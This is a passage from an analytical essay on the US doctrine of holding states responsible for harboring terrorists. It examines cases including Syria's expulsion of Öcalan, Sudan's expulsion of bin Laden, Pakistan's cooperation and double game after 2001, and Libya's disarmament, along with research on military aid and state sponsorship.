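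Assad's regime could decide within days and enforce the decision, as Pearlman and Atzili's theory requires. But it was also strong in 1987 and 1993, when it signed agreements and then broke them, so strength cannot explain why it complied in 1998. The threat had changed. By 1998 Turkey had some 200 F-16 fighters against about 40 modern Syrian combat aircraft, and Syria's army was tied down in Lebanon and opposite Israel. Turkey also settled for expulsion, which humiliated Assad less than extradition would have, and Mubarak's mediation let him make his promises partly to an Arab ally.

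It also helped Turkey that Syria's leaders did not share Öcalan's cause. Turkey later pressed the Kurdish leaders of northern Iraq over Öcalan's group, the PKK. They had fought the PKK at times, but handing fellow Kurds to Turkey would have done them serious political damage at home. In 2007 Iraq's Kurdish president reportedly said that he would not give Turkey even a Kurdish cat.

### Sudan, 1996

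Much of the pressure on Sudan in early 1996 was unrelated to Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Khartoum since 1991. Gunmen had tried to kill Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak in Ethiopia the previous June, and in January the Security Council called on Sudan to hand over three suspects and stop supporting terrorists. In April it decided that if Sudan did not comply by May 10, other governments were to cut the staff of Sudanese embassies and restrict visits by Sudanese officials. The United States already listed Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism and had withdrawn its diplomats from Khartoum.

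American officials made a separate, smaller demand that Sudan expel bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004) reports that in late 1995 American officials learned Sudan was discussing his expulsion with Saudi Arabia. The American ambassador, Timothy Carney, encouraged this. The Saudis did not want bin Laden and pointed out that they had revoked his citizenship. Sudan's defense minister later claimed that Sudan had offered bin Laden to the United States, but the commission found no credible evidence of this. Carney had instructions only to push for expulsion and had no legal basis to ask for more.

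Sandy Berger, President Clinton's former national security adviser, said the administration did not want to try bin Laden in the United States because a conviction would have been difficult, according to the South African Mail & Guardian's summary of Washington Post reporting. The first choice was "some place where justice is more 'streamlined'," meaning Saudi Arabia. After the Saudis refused, American officials settled for separating bin Laden from his businesses and contacts in Sudan.

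Osama bin Laden left Sudan in May 1996. Sudan told the Security Council in a letter (United Nations, 1996) that it had admitted him as a foreign investor, had asked him to go because of "doubts raised by certain countries," and could confirm that he had left.

Sudan gained little from expelling bin Laden. It did not hand over the three suspects, so the Security Council's sanctions stayed in force until September 2001. The expulsion also did not get Sudan off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism or prevent Clinton's 1998 missile strike. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) described the expulsion as Sudan opening the door "slightly" to better relations. Washington had reasons for not offering more in return, but another government considering whether to give up a guest would have seen little benefit in doing so.

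### Where the group goes next

Bin Laden moved to Afghanistan, where within months the Taliban controlled the area where he had settled. Expulsion from Sudan cost him much of the money he had invested there, so in the short run it did what the Americans wanted. But it also moved him from a country whose government answered letters from the Security Council to one whose rulers the United States found much harder to reach. According to SourceWatch's *Mansoor Ijaz/Sudan*, the American businessman Mansoor Ijaz, who had acted as a go-between, claimed that the Sudanese thought they could watch bin Laden better in Khartoum than others could elsewhere. The worry was reasonable, but nobody has confirmed Ijaz's claim, and he had an interest in defending his own role.

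The Palestinian guerrillas whom Hussein drove out of Jordan regrouped in Lebanon, which was much less able to control them. Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 and forced their leadership out to Tunisia, and in 1985 Israeli jets bombed its headquarters near Tunis. After Adana, Syria reportedly sent 300 to 400 PKK fighters to northern Iraq, where Baghdad had lost control to rival Kurdish parties. The groups that Bhutan cleared out in 2003 had come there because of India's own campaign against them.

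If Pearlman and Atzili are right, threats lead strong hosts to expel their groups, which tend to end up with weak hosts, on whom threats don't work. A state can therefore coerce every capable government and still find the group in a place where there is no government it can coerce.

After Öcalan left Syria, Greece nearly arrested him. Russia's parliament voted to give him asylum, but the government, under American pressure, made him leave after about two weeks. He then went to Italy, where he asked for asylum and attracted so much publicity that two-thirds of respondents to an unscientific Turkish newspaper poll thought Turkey had been better off with him in Syria. He soon left Italy, and Turkish agents seized him in Kenya in February 1999. He has been in a Turkish prison ever since.

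The United States and Turkey pressed a series of host governments that had trade, alliances and reputations to lose. The Taliban had much less to lose when bin Laden became their guest. Turkey also wanted Öcalan for trial, whereas in 1996 the United States had no charges against bin Laden and was content for him to leave. Capturing Öcalan did not end the PKK. Northern Iraq became its main base, and Turkey sent its own aircraft and troops there for years afterwards.

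## Pakistan after September 11

Pakistan received its list of American demands a week before the Taliban did, and accepted them within a day. It had done more than any other country to keep the Taliban in power, though it had not sheltered the September 11 attackers itself. The National Security Archive (2007), a Washington research group that publishes secret government papers, released American files on how Pakistan had funded, armed and advised the Taliban. A strict reading of the harboring doctrine could have made Pakistan the next target after Afghanistan, but the United States needed its airspace and roads. General Pervez Musharraf, who had seized power in 1999, also wanted a bargain because his country was under American sanctions over the coup and over its nuclear and missile programs.

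### The seven demands

Lieutenant General Mahmud Ahmed, head of Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, was visiting Washington at the time of the attacks. On September 12 he and Pakistan's ambassador, Maleeha Lodhi, met Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, for about fifteen minutes. According to an American cable in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011), Armitage told them Pakistan faced "a black-and-white choice, with no grey." Mahmud promised "unqualified support" before he knew what the United States would ask for. The next day Armitage handed him a list of seven demands and, according to the Pakistani magazine Newsline (2003), told him it was not negotiable.

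*Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, summarizes the seven points. The National Security Archive (2010) later published a fuller text from the cables.

| Demand | What followed |
|---|---|
| Stop al-Qaeda at the border, intercept arms shipments and end all logistical support for bin Laden | Pakistan sent troops to the border, but many al-Qaeda members got through |
| Give blanket overflight and landing rights | Pakistan opened its airspace, with limits |
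| Give American and allied personnel access to ports, airbases and border positions | American forces used airfields, including Jacobabad and Shamsi |
| Provide intelligence immediately | Joint work with American agencies led to arrests |
| Continue to condemn terrorist attacks publicly | Pakistan did so |
| Cut off fuel, recruits and military supplies to the Taliban | Fighters and supplies later crossed from Pakistan again |
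| If the evidence strongly implicated bin Laden and the Taliban still harbored him, break relations, end support for the Taliban and help destroy him | Pakistan broke relations in November 2001, but Taliban leaders later lived in its cities |

An American official could check whether Pakistan had met most of these demands, but could not do the same for Bush's later demand that the Taliban hand over every person in the terrorists' support structure. The seventh demand on Pakistan also depended on evidence, a condition Bush refused to grant the Taliban, but it did not settle who would judge that evidence.

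Secretary of State Colin Powell told the National Security Council that same afternoon that Musharraf had agreed to everything. The next day Musharraf told the American ambassador, Wendy Chamberlin, that he accepted "without conditions" and that his commanders concurred. He then sought clarification on whether the United States meant to strike only bin Laden and his supporters or the Taliban as well, and said that Pakistan wanted a friendly government in Kabul. He expected to pay a "domestic price" and needed to show Pakistanis some benefit.

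Some of the clarifications became limits on Pakistan's cooperation. In his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, Musharraf wrote that he had given American aircraft only a narrow flight corridor, refused the United States the use of naval ports, and opened two airfields for logistics and aircraft recovery.

### The disputed threat

In September 2006 Musharraf told the American television program *60 Minutes* that Armitage had threatened to bomb Pakistan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Threatened to Bomb Pakistan, Musharraf Says*, he said Mahmud had quoted Armitage as saying, "Be prepared to go back to the Stone Age." Armitage denied making the threat. In a National Public Radio story carried by WUSF (2006), Armitage said he had told Mahmud that Pakistan had to decide whether it was with the United States or against it. He added that it would have been out of character to threaten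 force "when I was not authorized to do so."

Musharraf was not at the meeting. He heard the words from Mahmud, who wanted to avoid a war against the Taliban and might have made them harsher. Musharraf was also promoting a book. At the White House a few days later, he declined to elaborate because of his contract with the publisher, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Bush said he was "taken aback by the harshness of the words," and a White House spokesman suggested "a classic failure to communicate." Lodhi, who was at the meeting, remembered that Armitage and Mahmud were both very tense and that Armitage said, "History begins today for the United States."

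Armitage's exact words probably made little difference. The 9/11 Commission found that Bush's senior advisers concluded on September 13 that Pakistan too would be at risk if it decided not to help. Armitage may therefore have truly lacked authority to threaten anyone on September 12, a day before his superiors took up the question. Musharraf had also worked out the danger for himself. He wrote in his memoir that he had war-gamed the United States as an adversary and decided that Pakistan could not withstand it. He also wrote that India was eager to offer the Americans its own bases. In *Back to the Stone Age*, the historian Nick Cullather thought that Armitage might never have used the phrase, but that Musharraf recognized an old American claim to decide which countries had a future.

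### What the pressure obtained

Within weeks, American aircraft were crossing Pakistan to reach landlocked Afghanistan, and the port of Karachi and two border roads became the war's main supply line. By mid-November, the American embassy was describing Pakistan's cooperation as "unstinting." Musharraf had replaced Mahmud as head of the ISI and put five prominent Islamist leaders under house arrest.

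Pakistani forces also captured several of al-Qaeda's most important members, usually with American help. They caught Abu Zubaydah, who had moved recruits through al-Qaeda's camps, in Faisalabad in March 2002. In September they caught Ramzi bin al-Shibh, who had coordinated the September 11 plot from Germany, in Karachi. They caught Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had devised the plot, in Rawalpindi in March 2003.

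The United States lifted sanctions on Pakistan and increased aid in return for its cooperation. By November 2001, planned aid had risen from about $75 million spread over several years to well over $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019) puts total aid and reimbursements for fiscal years 2002 to 2018 at $34.2 billion, excluding covert payments. Security aid made up $8.3 billion and economic aid $11.3 billion, including $1.5 billion that Pakistan could use to cancel debts to the United States. The remaining $14.6 billion reimbursed Pakistan for supporting American-led military operations, which is technically not foreign aid.

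### The groups Pakistan left alone

Pakistan did much less about two Afghan groups that were killing American soldiers. The Afghan Taliban's leaders settled around the city of Quetta. The Haqqani network, their ally, ran its war from North Waziristan, one of the tribal areas along the border.

In October 2002 Richard Haass, the State Department's director of policy planning, told a Pakistani military official that al-Qaeda's core was now in Pakistan. The official denied that it had safe havens there. Ronald Neumann, the American ambassador in Kabul, blamed the Taliban's resurgence in 2005 on four years of sanctuary. The State Department wrote in a paper for the vice president that some Taliban leaders operated "with relative impunity" in Pakistani cities and might still have support in the lower ranks of the ISI. In August 2007 Musharraf himself said there was no doubt that Afghan militants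 had support from Pakistani soil.

Pakistan did occasionally arrest Taliban leaders. In February 2010 it arrested the group's deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, in Karachi. Many observers suspected that it did so because he had been talking to the Afghan government without Pakistan's permission.

Pakistan had a serious defense, part of which was that it lacked the capacity to control the tribal areas. The state had always governed them loosely, through local elders. Haass's Pakistani contact said that American firepower at Tora Bora in late 2001 had intimidated the tribes enough for the army to move freely for a while, but that it could no longer do so. After visiting Waziristan in January 2005, American diplomats judged the Pakistani authorities there "clearly committed" to driving out foreign fighters. They also attributed some of the difficulty to Pakistan's own policy in the 1980s, when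 it weakened the elders by heavily funding religious parties for the war against the Soviet Union. Lack of capacity is a weaker defense for Quetta, a city with a large army garrison.

Pakistan also feared India. According to an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Pakistani officers had worried for decades about facing hostile governments on two fronts. India had supported the Northern Alliance, and Musharraf repeatedly asked the Americans to keep the Alliance out of Kabul. On November 10, 2001, Bush stood beside Musharraf in New York and said he would encourage the Alliance not to enter the city, but it entered three days later. In Pakistan's view, the United States had failed to deliver the one thing Musharraf had asked for about Afghanistan's future.

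Joining the American campaign also led to heavy losses in Pakistan. Militants who opposed the alliance united as the Pakistani Taliban in 2007 and turned against the state. By most counts, violence killed more than 60,000 people in Pakistan in the two decades after September 11, including more than 20,000 civilians and far more soldiers and police than the United States lost in Afghanistan. In December 2014, gunmen killed more than 130 children at an army-run school in Peshawar.

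Pakistan's losses refute the charge that it did nothing, but they came mostly from fighting militants who were attacking Pakistan. When the army finally launched a major offensive in North Waziristan in 2014, many of the Haqqani network's fighters had already left, and American officials suspected that someone had warned them.

### Why the payments continued

American officials could count flights, trucks and prisoners, but they could not easily tell whether an ISI officer still met a Taliban commander or whether a failed raid had been meant to fail. Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues argue in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* that governments often cannot tell a state that sponsors terrorists from one that merely hosts them. If they punish sponsors and help hosts, sponsors have a reason to pose as helpless hosts. Pakistan was hard to classify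 because it was fighting some groups, could not reach others and was protecting a few.

The United States also depended on Pakistan's roads, so punishing Pakistan would have hurt its own troops. American military aid may also have weakened Pakistan's incentive to defeat the militants on its soil. Navin Bapat's *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (2011) models this problem as a game. The donor decides how much military aid to give. The host then attacks the group on its soil, only defends itself, or negotiates. If the host and the group settle, the donor decides whether to continue the aid. The rounds repeat until the group loses, the host's government falls, or the host and the group make a deal.

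Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose the group's attacks cost the host 4 a year if it only contains the group. Destroying the group costs 12 once, and a deal costs 1 a year in concessions. The donor pays 10 a year, but only while the group is active and the host is officially fighting it. Over ten years the host's results are:

| Host's choice | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
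| Contain the group | −40 | 60 |
| Destroy it | −12 | −12 |
| Make a deal with it | −10 | −10 |

Without aid, the host's best choice is a deal, destroying the group is a close second, and containment is the worst. Aid makes containment the best choice, as would any payment above 3 a year.

The donor may understand all this and still pay. If attacks by a contained group cost it 5 a year and the aid costs 10, containment costs it 15 a year. That is cheaper than a deal that leaves the group free to attack abroad at a cost of 20 a year. In Bapat's model, this is why the United States keeps giving aid that does not disarm terrorists. The aid discourages hosts from settling with the terrorists and so helps keep them out of power.

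Both sides could do better if the donor promised the same 10 a year for ten years after the group was gone. The host would end up with 88 instead of 60, and the donor would spend 100 instead of losing 150. But once the group was gone, the donor would have no reason to keep paying, and the host would know it. Pakistanis thought this had happened before. In November 2001 the American embassy reported a common complaint that Pakistan had helped in Afghanistan twenty years earlier and then "America walked away and deserted us."

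Data on other countries suggest that such fears are reasonable. Boutton (2015), in *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket*, describes research with David Carter finding that American aid followed anti-American terrorism, so a country became less important to the United States as attacks declined. American aid to Yemen fell in 2005. After al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch tried to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official called the plots "a blessing for us."

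Bapat tested his model on terrorist groups active between 1997 and 2006. According to *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard* (Kim, Li and Sandler, 2021), he estimated that American military aid lengthened a group's survival by 59 percent. Kim, Li and Sandler repeated the analysis, adding British, French and German aid, and found increases between 30 and 128 percent, depending on the donor and the method.

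The size of these estimates is doubtful, because donors send the most aid where groups are hardest to defeat. Researchers try to correct for this with a variable that affects aid but does not otherwise affect the groups. Bapat used the host's population and regime type, but Kim and colleagues rejected these because both can affect how long a group lasts. They used the donor's total government spending instead. That figure is the same for every host in a given year, so it is hard to separate the effect of aid from anything else that changed over time.

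Boutton offered another explanation that fits Pakistan better. His *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2014) found that American aid was associated with less terrorism in countries without a rival state and more in countries with one. He argued that a government with a rival spends the aid on arming against it and plays up the terrorist threat to keep the aid coming. He saw the Haqqani network as Pakistan's insurance against having to face India alone if the United States withdrew. The political scientist Christine Fair (2009) had also concluded that Pakistan's intentions and its view of its own security mattered more than the amount of aid. If Boutton and Fair are right, cutting off the money would not have made Pakistan abandon the Afghan groups.

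### The raid on bin Laden and the end of aid

On May 2, 2011, American commandos flew by helicopter from Afghanistan to Abbottabad, a garrison town north of Islamabad, and killed Osama bin Laden. He had lived for more than five years in a walled house less than a mile from Pakistan's main military academy. President Obama had not told Pakistan in advance, for fear that someone would warn bin Laden.

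The killing of Osama bin Laden left many people wondering whether Pakistan's intelligence agencies had been complicit or incompetent (Fair 2012, *Pakistan in 2011*). A Pakistani commission of inquiry, whose report leaked in 2013, blamed negligence and incompetence at almost every level but could not rule out that some officials had helped him. American officials said they had no evidence that Pakistan's top leaders knew where he was, and the papers they published from his house contained none.

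Bush had written the doctrine with bin Laden in mind, yet Obama issued no ultimatum to Pakistan, bin Laden's new host. The United States had killed bin Laden without Pakistan's help, as it would later kill Zawahiri in Kabul without the Taliban's. Pakistan also had nuclear weapons, and about 100,000 American troops in Afghanistan still depended partly on its roads for supplies.

In September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the Haqqani network acted as "a veritable arm" of the ISI. Two months later NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at border posts. Pakistan closed the ground and air routes until July 2012, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the United States was sorry for the deaths. Pakistan, though under American pressure, was now coercing the United States. Supplies had to take longer northern routes, which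 American officials said cost about $100 million a month more. Congress responded by refusing to reimburse Pakistan for the months of the closure.

Congress then tied part of the reimbursements to action against the Haqqani network. It set aside $1.4 billion for fiscal years 2015 to 2018 that Pakistan could receive only if the administration certified that the country had met the conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the Obama nor the Trump administration made that certification. Total American funding fell from $2.2 billion in fiscal 2014 to $590 million in 2017.

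On January 1, 2018, President Trump complained on Twitter that the United States had given Pakistan more than $33 billion in 15 years and received nothing but "lies & deceit." The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called the second part of the claim false. The sum was close to the official total, but more than two-fifths of that total was reimbursement for Pakistan's support. On January 4, the State Department suspended most security aid until Pakistan took decisive action against the Afghan Taliban and the Haqqani network. Funding for fiscal 2018 came to $108 million.

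Pakistan did not turn on either group. That October it released Baradar at the Americans' request, and he became the Taliban's chief negotiator in Doha. This outcome counts against any simple claim that Pakistan protected the groups for the money. It fits Boutton's account and also Bapat's, since a host that loses its aid may prefer a deal to a fight. The suspension also came late, when the United States had far fewer troops in Afghanistan, so it needed Pakistan less and Pakistan could expect it to leave. Pakistan got a Taliban government in Kabul in 2021, and has since gone to war with it over militants it accuses the Taliban of sheltering.

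Pakistan did more under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The task force put Pakistan on its "grey list" in June 2018. The list carries no formal sanctions, but banks and investors are warier of countries on it. Pakistan could leave the list by completing a plan of 27 steps, later extended to 34. In 2020 its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the group that killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, of financing terrorism. In 2022 they convicted Sajid Mir, an organizer of that attack, after Pakistani officials had reportedly claimed that he was dead. The task force sent inspectors to Pakistan and removed it from the list in October 2022.

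The threat from the Financial Action Task Force was modest but specific, it came from many governments at once, and Pakistan could see how to end it. Pakistan was also short of foreign currency and negotiating with the International Monetary Fund, so its standing with lenders mattered more than usual. But the task force checked laws, prosecutions and frozen accounts, which outsiders can see. The convictions did not persuade India that Pakistan had given up its militants, and in 2025 India bombed sites in Pakistan that it said belonged to them.

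## Whether the doctrine reduced state support for terrorism

Pakistan gave the United States most of what it asked for in September 2001 but kept sheltering some of the groups Washington most wanted to stop. Whether the doctrine reduced state support for terrorism more widely depends on whether other governments changed their behavior after Bush's threat, and whether they would have done so without it. Governments hide this kind of support, but researchers can still learn much about the changes from the record. They have to estimate what would have happened without the threat.

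### Why success is hard to see

The doctrine's failures are much easier to see than its successes. Suppose that in 2002 an armed group asked a government for permission to open an office in its capital, and the government refused because an official remembered what had happened to the Taliban. The group went elsewhere, and no newspaper reported the refusal. A researcher who later counted sponsors of terrorism would record a zero for that country and for a neighbor that no group had ever approached, although the doctrine had worked only in the first. If the government had agreed, someone would eventually have found the office.

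A researcher could test the doctrine's effect by comparing governments it threatened with governments it did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve threatened governments supported terrorists in 2000 and only six did in 2005. Suppose support also halved among eighteen other governments, which were not threatened because the groups they backed fought only local wars and so lacked the "global reach" Bush specified. Then something else, perhaps a shortage of money, was probably reducing support everywhere.

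Comparing threatened governments with unthreatened ones is difficult because every government heard Bush's speech, including those whose groups had no global reach. Washington also chose whom to threaten, and it tended to spare governments that were already cooperating. Bush left Libya out of the "axis of evil" in January 2002, for example, by one account because British officials feared that naming it would wreck secret talks. If researchers count Libya as unthreatened, they will underestimate the effect of threats.

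### What the studies measure

Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* (2005) makes the best theoretical case that sponsors can be deterred. Like Schelling, they think a threat has to come with an offer. They argue that a powerful state's response will probably be proportional to the attack, so a government with strong defenses may get away with backing small attacks but not large ones. The record before 2001 supports the claim about small attacks. They cite a count of 2,400 terrorist incidents against the United States between 1983 and 1998, and the United States responded with military force three times.

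Their article sets out a framework, and its main case study covers armed groups in the southern Philippines rather than state sponsors. In the twenty years before September 2001, two attacks carried out with a government's direct help each killed more than a hundred Americans: the Beirut barracks bombing of 1983, which an American court later blamed on Iran, and the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. If such attacks had continued at the same rate, the chance of seeing none in the next twenty years would have been roughly 14 percent. There were none, which is mild evidence that something had changed, but the last such attack had come almost thirteen years before Bush spoke.

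Statistical studies have mostly examined other questions. Maoz and San-Akca (2012), in *Rivalry and State Support of Non-State Armed Groups (NAGs), 1946-2001*, found that governments back armed groups as a calculated move against rival states, and that this backing is associated with a higher likelihood of the rivalry escalating. If sponsors weigh risks in this way, a threat could in principle influence them. But the data end in 2001, the year the doctrine began, so they cannot show whether the doctrine influenced sponsors.

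The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden has a dataset that covers 1975 to 2017, so it includes years before and after 2001. But it records outside support in armed conflicts generally, including support for governments. After 2011 the United States, Turkey and several Gulf states armed rebels in Syria, so a total that includes their aid may rise for reasons unrelated to al-Qaeda's hosts. Conversely, if the doctrine merely taught sponsors to hide their payments, the count would fall even though the groups still got their money.

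Carter (2012), in *A Blessing or a Curse?*, used newly collected data to study how state sponsorship affects a group's survival. Money and other resources from a sponsor helped groups hold together. But when a group had a safe haven in its sponsor's territory, the state it was attacking was more likely to destroy it by force. Carter argues that a government sheltering a group may inform on it to avoid a damaging conflict with the group's target. If so, pressure on hosts works by getting them to inform on groups, which they would never admit in public. But the same pattern could appear if groups with a known location were simply easier to bomb.

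Researchers also can't use the number of attacks as a stand-in for the number of sponsors. The University of Kansas' *State sponsorship of religiously motivated terrorism leads to more suicide attacks* (2020) describes research by a different political scientist named Carter that linked sponsorship of religious groups to more suicide attacks. But many suicide bombers belong to groups without a sponsor. Trager and Zagorcheva's figures show 100 suicide attacks in the 1990s and 174 from 2000 to 2003, but this doesn't mean that state sponsorship increased by the same proportion.

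### Libya

People who think the doctrine worked usually cite Libya, whose ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, had armed and paid foreign militants since the 1970s. On April 5, 1986, a bomb in a Berlin discotheque killed three people, two of them American soldiers, and intercepted messages pointed to Libya. Ten days later American aircraft bombed targets in and around Tripoli and Benghazi. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *America's First Strike Against Terrorism*, the raid was meant to punish Qaddafi, make it harder for him to mount further attacks and dissuade him from sponsoring terrorism.

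Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?* follows the case to 2003 and quotes American officials who disagreed about the effect of the 1986 raid. Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that Qaddafi "quieted down" after some vengeful attacks. A 1997 Pentagon study found that Libya had waged a revenge campaign for years. Collins's 2004 study, *Dissuading State Support of Terrorism*, helps explain the disagreement. Libyan-backed attacks became less frequent after the raid and the American sanctions of the same year, but they killed far more people. The Lockerbie bomb killed 270 in December 1988, and a bomb on a French airliner killed 171 over Niger nine months later.

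| Period | Pressure or offer | What Libya did |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | American bombing and sanctions | Backed fewer but deadlier attacks |
| 1992–93 | United Nations sanctions on flights, arms, oil equipment and funds abroad | Largely ended its support for terrorism; restarted its nuclear program in 1995 |
| 1998–99 | A compromise on where to try the Lockerbie suspects; assurances that the trial would not be used against the regime | Handed over two suspects, expelled a Palestinian terrorist group and offered to give up its weapons programs |
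| 2000–02 | Secret talks stopped, then resumed; the American doctrine and the Afghan war | Gave the United States information on terrorists, but bought and tested nuclear equipment |
| March–August 2003 | Invasion of Iraq; a promise to lift the UN sanctions | Accepted civil liability for Lockerbie and agreed to pay $2.7 billion |
| October–December 2003 | Seizure of a nuclear shipment; further assurances | Agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs |

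Collins credited United Nations sanctions with ending Libya's sponsorship of terrorism, since nobody had linked Qaddafi's government to an attack on Americans in the following decade. The study compares three kinds of pressure on the same country under the same ruler. But the pressures came one after another, while conditions in Libya were also changing. Its economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993, partly because of low oil prices and Qaddafi's mismanagement, and army officers apparently tried to overthrow him. Islamist rebels were fighting his regime, which in 1998 obtained the first Interpol arrest warrant for bin Laden. Qaddafi therefore had his own reasons to turn against militants.

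Libya had stopped supporting terrorism well before September 2001. It surrendered the Lockerbie suspects in April 1999 and that same year expelled the Abu Nidal organization, a Palestinian group it had sheltered. The harboring doctrine cannot have caused these changes, because they came two years before it.

The doctrine may have contributed to Libya's agreement to give up its weapons programs. President Bush and Vice President Cheney credited both the doctrine and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Cheney pointed out that Libya announced its decision only days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Martin Indyk, who had led the secret talks under Clinton, replied that Libya had offered to give up the programs in May 1999. His argument is weakened by the fact that Libya received two advanced centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, in September 2000 and ordered 10,000 more.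 But the doctrine doesn't seem to have frightened Libya much at first. Around the end of 2001, Libya obtained a bomb design from the network of A.Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, and it kept testing centrifuges through 2002.

British officials thought the Libyans were ready "to deal for real" by March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached. In October the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and American and British experts were soon inspecting Libyan sites. Jentleson and Whytock concluded that force mattered but was probably not the most important factor. They gave more weight to sanctions, the evidence from the ship, and a strategy that matched each Libyan concession with a specific reward.

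Libya's oil revenue roughly doubled between 1998 and the early 2000s, so it did not settle out of desperation. Jentleson and Whytock pointed instead to officials around Qaddafi who wanted foreign investment, and to an oil industry that American companies had built and only American technology could modernize. Libya may also have lost little by giving up the weapons. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to Get the Bomb* (2016), its nuclear program had failed repeatedly for three decades.

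At almost every stage, the Libyans asked for assurance that the United States wanted to change their policies, not remove them from power. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on coercing Libya, treats dropping regime change as essential, because Qaddafi could never concede to it. Removing him had been the underlying goal in the Reagan years, and some of Bush's officials still wanted it. One of them, John Bolton, pushed for a greater role in the talks, but the British reportedly persuaded the White House to keep him off the negotiating team. Bush's doctrine promised to treat any government that harbored terrorists as a hostile regime, but the Libyan deal depended on assuring a government with a long record of sponsoring terrorism that it could stay in power.

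In 2011 the United States and its allies bombed Libya during an uprising against Qaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. The bombing was unrelated to Lockerbie or weapons, but other governments still took note. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* reports that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, told Iranians that their country would not follow Libya's path. North Korean state media said in 2016 that Qaddafi had met destruction after giving up his nuclear program. A state that tries to coerce another in the future can make the same offer that won over Qaddafi, but the offer will be harder to believe.

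### Syria and Iran after 2001

Syria and Iran heard the same threats, and both cooperated at first. Syria gave the United States intelligence on al-Qaeda, and in 2002 a senior State Department official said this had helped save American lives. But neither government stopped supporting the groups it cared about most.

Powell went to Damascus in May 2003, a few weeks after American troops took Baghdad, and asked President Bashar al-Assad to close the offices of Hamas and other Palestinian groups. Syria reported some closures, but the groups' leaders stayed and kept working. Meanwhile, foreign fighters crossed from Syria into Iraq to attack American troops. Records that the Americans captured near Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007 listed roughly 600 who had entered in about a year. How far Assad's officials organized this traffic is disputed, but they could have done more to stop it.

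The United States imposed new sanctions on Syria in 2004. In October 2008 American commandos crossed into Syria and killed a smuggler who had been moving fighters into Iraq, but they did not attack the Syrian government. Hamas's leaders left Damascus in 2012 because they would not back Assad in the Syrian civil war. An analyst who looked only at the closure of their offices might have credited the doctrine.

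Several al-Qaeda leaders and members of bin Laden's family fled from Afghanistan to Iran. Iran deported some and from 2003 kept others under guard, including Saif al-Adel, a senior al-Qaeda military commander. After the Riyadh bombings of May 2003, American officials said al-Qaeda members in Iran had been involved, and Washington broke off quiet talks with Iran. Iran reportedly offered to trade its prisoners for members of an Iranian opposition group whom American troops had disarmed in Iraq, but the Bush administration refused.

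It is hard to say whether Iran was harboring these men. It had detained them, which is part of what Bush demanded of the Taliban, but it would not hand them to the United States. Letters from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad show that al-Qaeda distrusted the Iranians and complained about how they treated its people. Iran may have wanted the men as hostages, to discourage al-Qaeda from attacking it. In 2015 Iran released al-Adel and several others, reportedly in exchange for an Iranian diplomat whom al-Qaeda was holding in Yemen.

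By 2020 the case for calling Iran a host was stronger. That August, gunmen in Tehran killed Abu Muhammad al-Masri, al-Qaeda's second-ranking leader, reportedly on Israel's orders and at the request of the United States. In January 2021 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Iran the new Afghanistan. In 2023 the State Department said that Saif al-Adel had become al-Qaeda's de facto leader and was living in Iran, which Iran denied.

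Iran also kept arming Hezbollah and began arming Shiite militias in Iraq. The Pentagon later estimated that these militias had killed at least 603 American troops between 2003 and 2011. The militias killed most of them a few at a time, which fits Trager and Zagorcheva's argument that sponsors are easier to deter from large attacks than from small ones. The invasion of Iraq may have increased Iran's and Syria's support for armed groups. Both governments had reason to fear they would be next, and a United States stuck in Iraq could not easily invade them.

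Trager and Zagorcheva warned that a threat credible against one group may not be credible against many at once, because the threatening state's resources are limited. In late 2007 the United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq and 25,000 in Afghanistan, leaving few to threaten anyone else.

Libya settled while Syria and Iran remained defiant, which suggests that an offer matters as much as a threat. Three cases cannot prove this, since the countries differed in other ways. Unlike Syria and Iran, Libya did not border Iraq. By 2003 it also no longer depended on any armed group, while Iran used Hezbollah as one of its main means of deterring Israel.

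### What the Afghan war did to the threat

The war in Afghanistan killed more than 2,400 American service members. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated that the war cost the United States about $2.3 trillion, and it ended with the Taliban back in power. Under Trager and Zagorcheva's test, a threat is credible only if carrying it out would leave the threatening state no worse off in the long run than doing nothing. After 2021, a government considering sheltering a terrorist group could reasonably doubt that another occupation would pass that test.

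The Taliban's return to power softened the punishment less than it might seem. If a regime values each future year in power 10 percent less than the year before, then a regime that is out of power for the first twenty years and rules without interruption afterward still loses 88 percent of the value of staying in power, which would be a disaster for most rulers.

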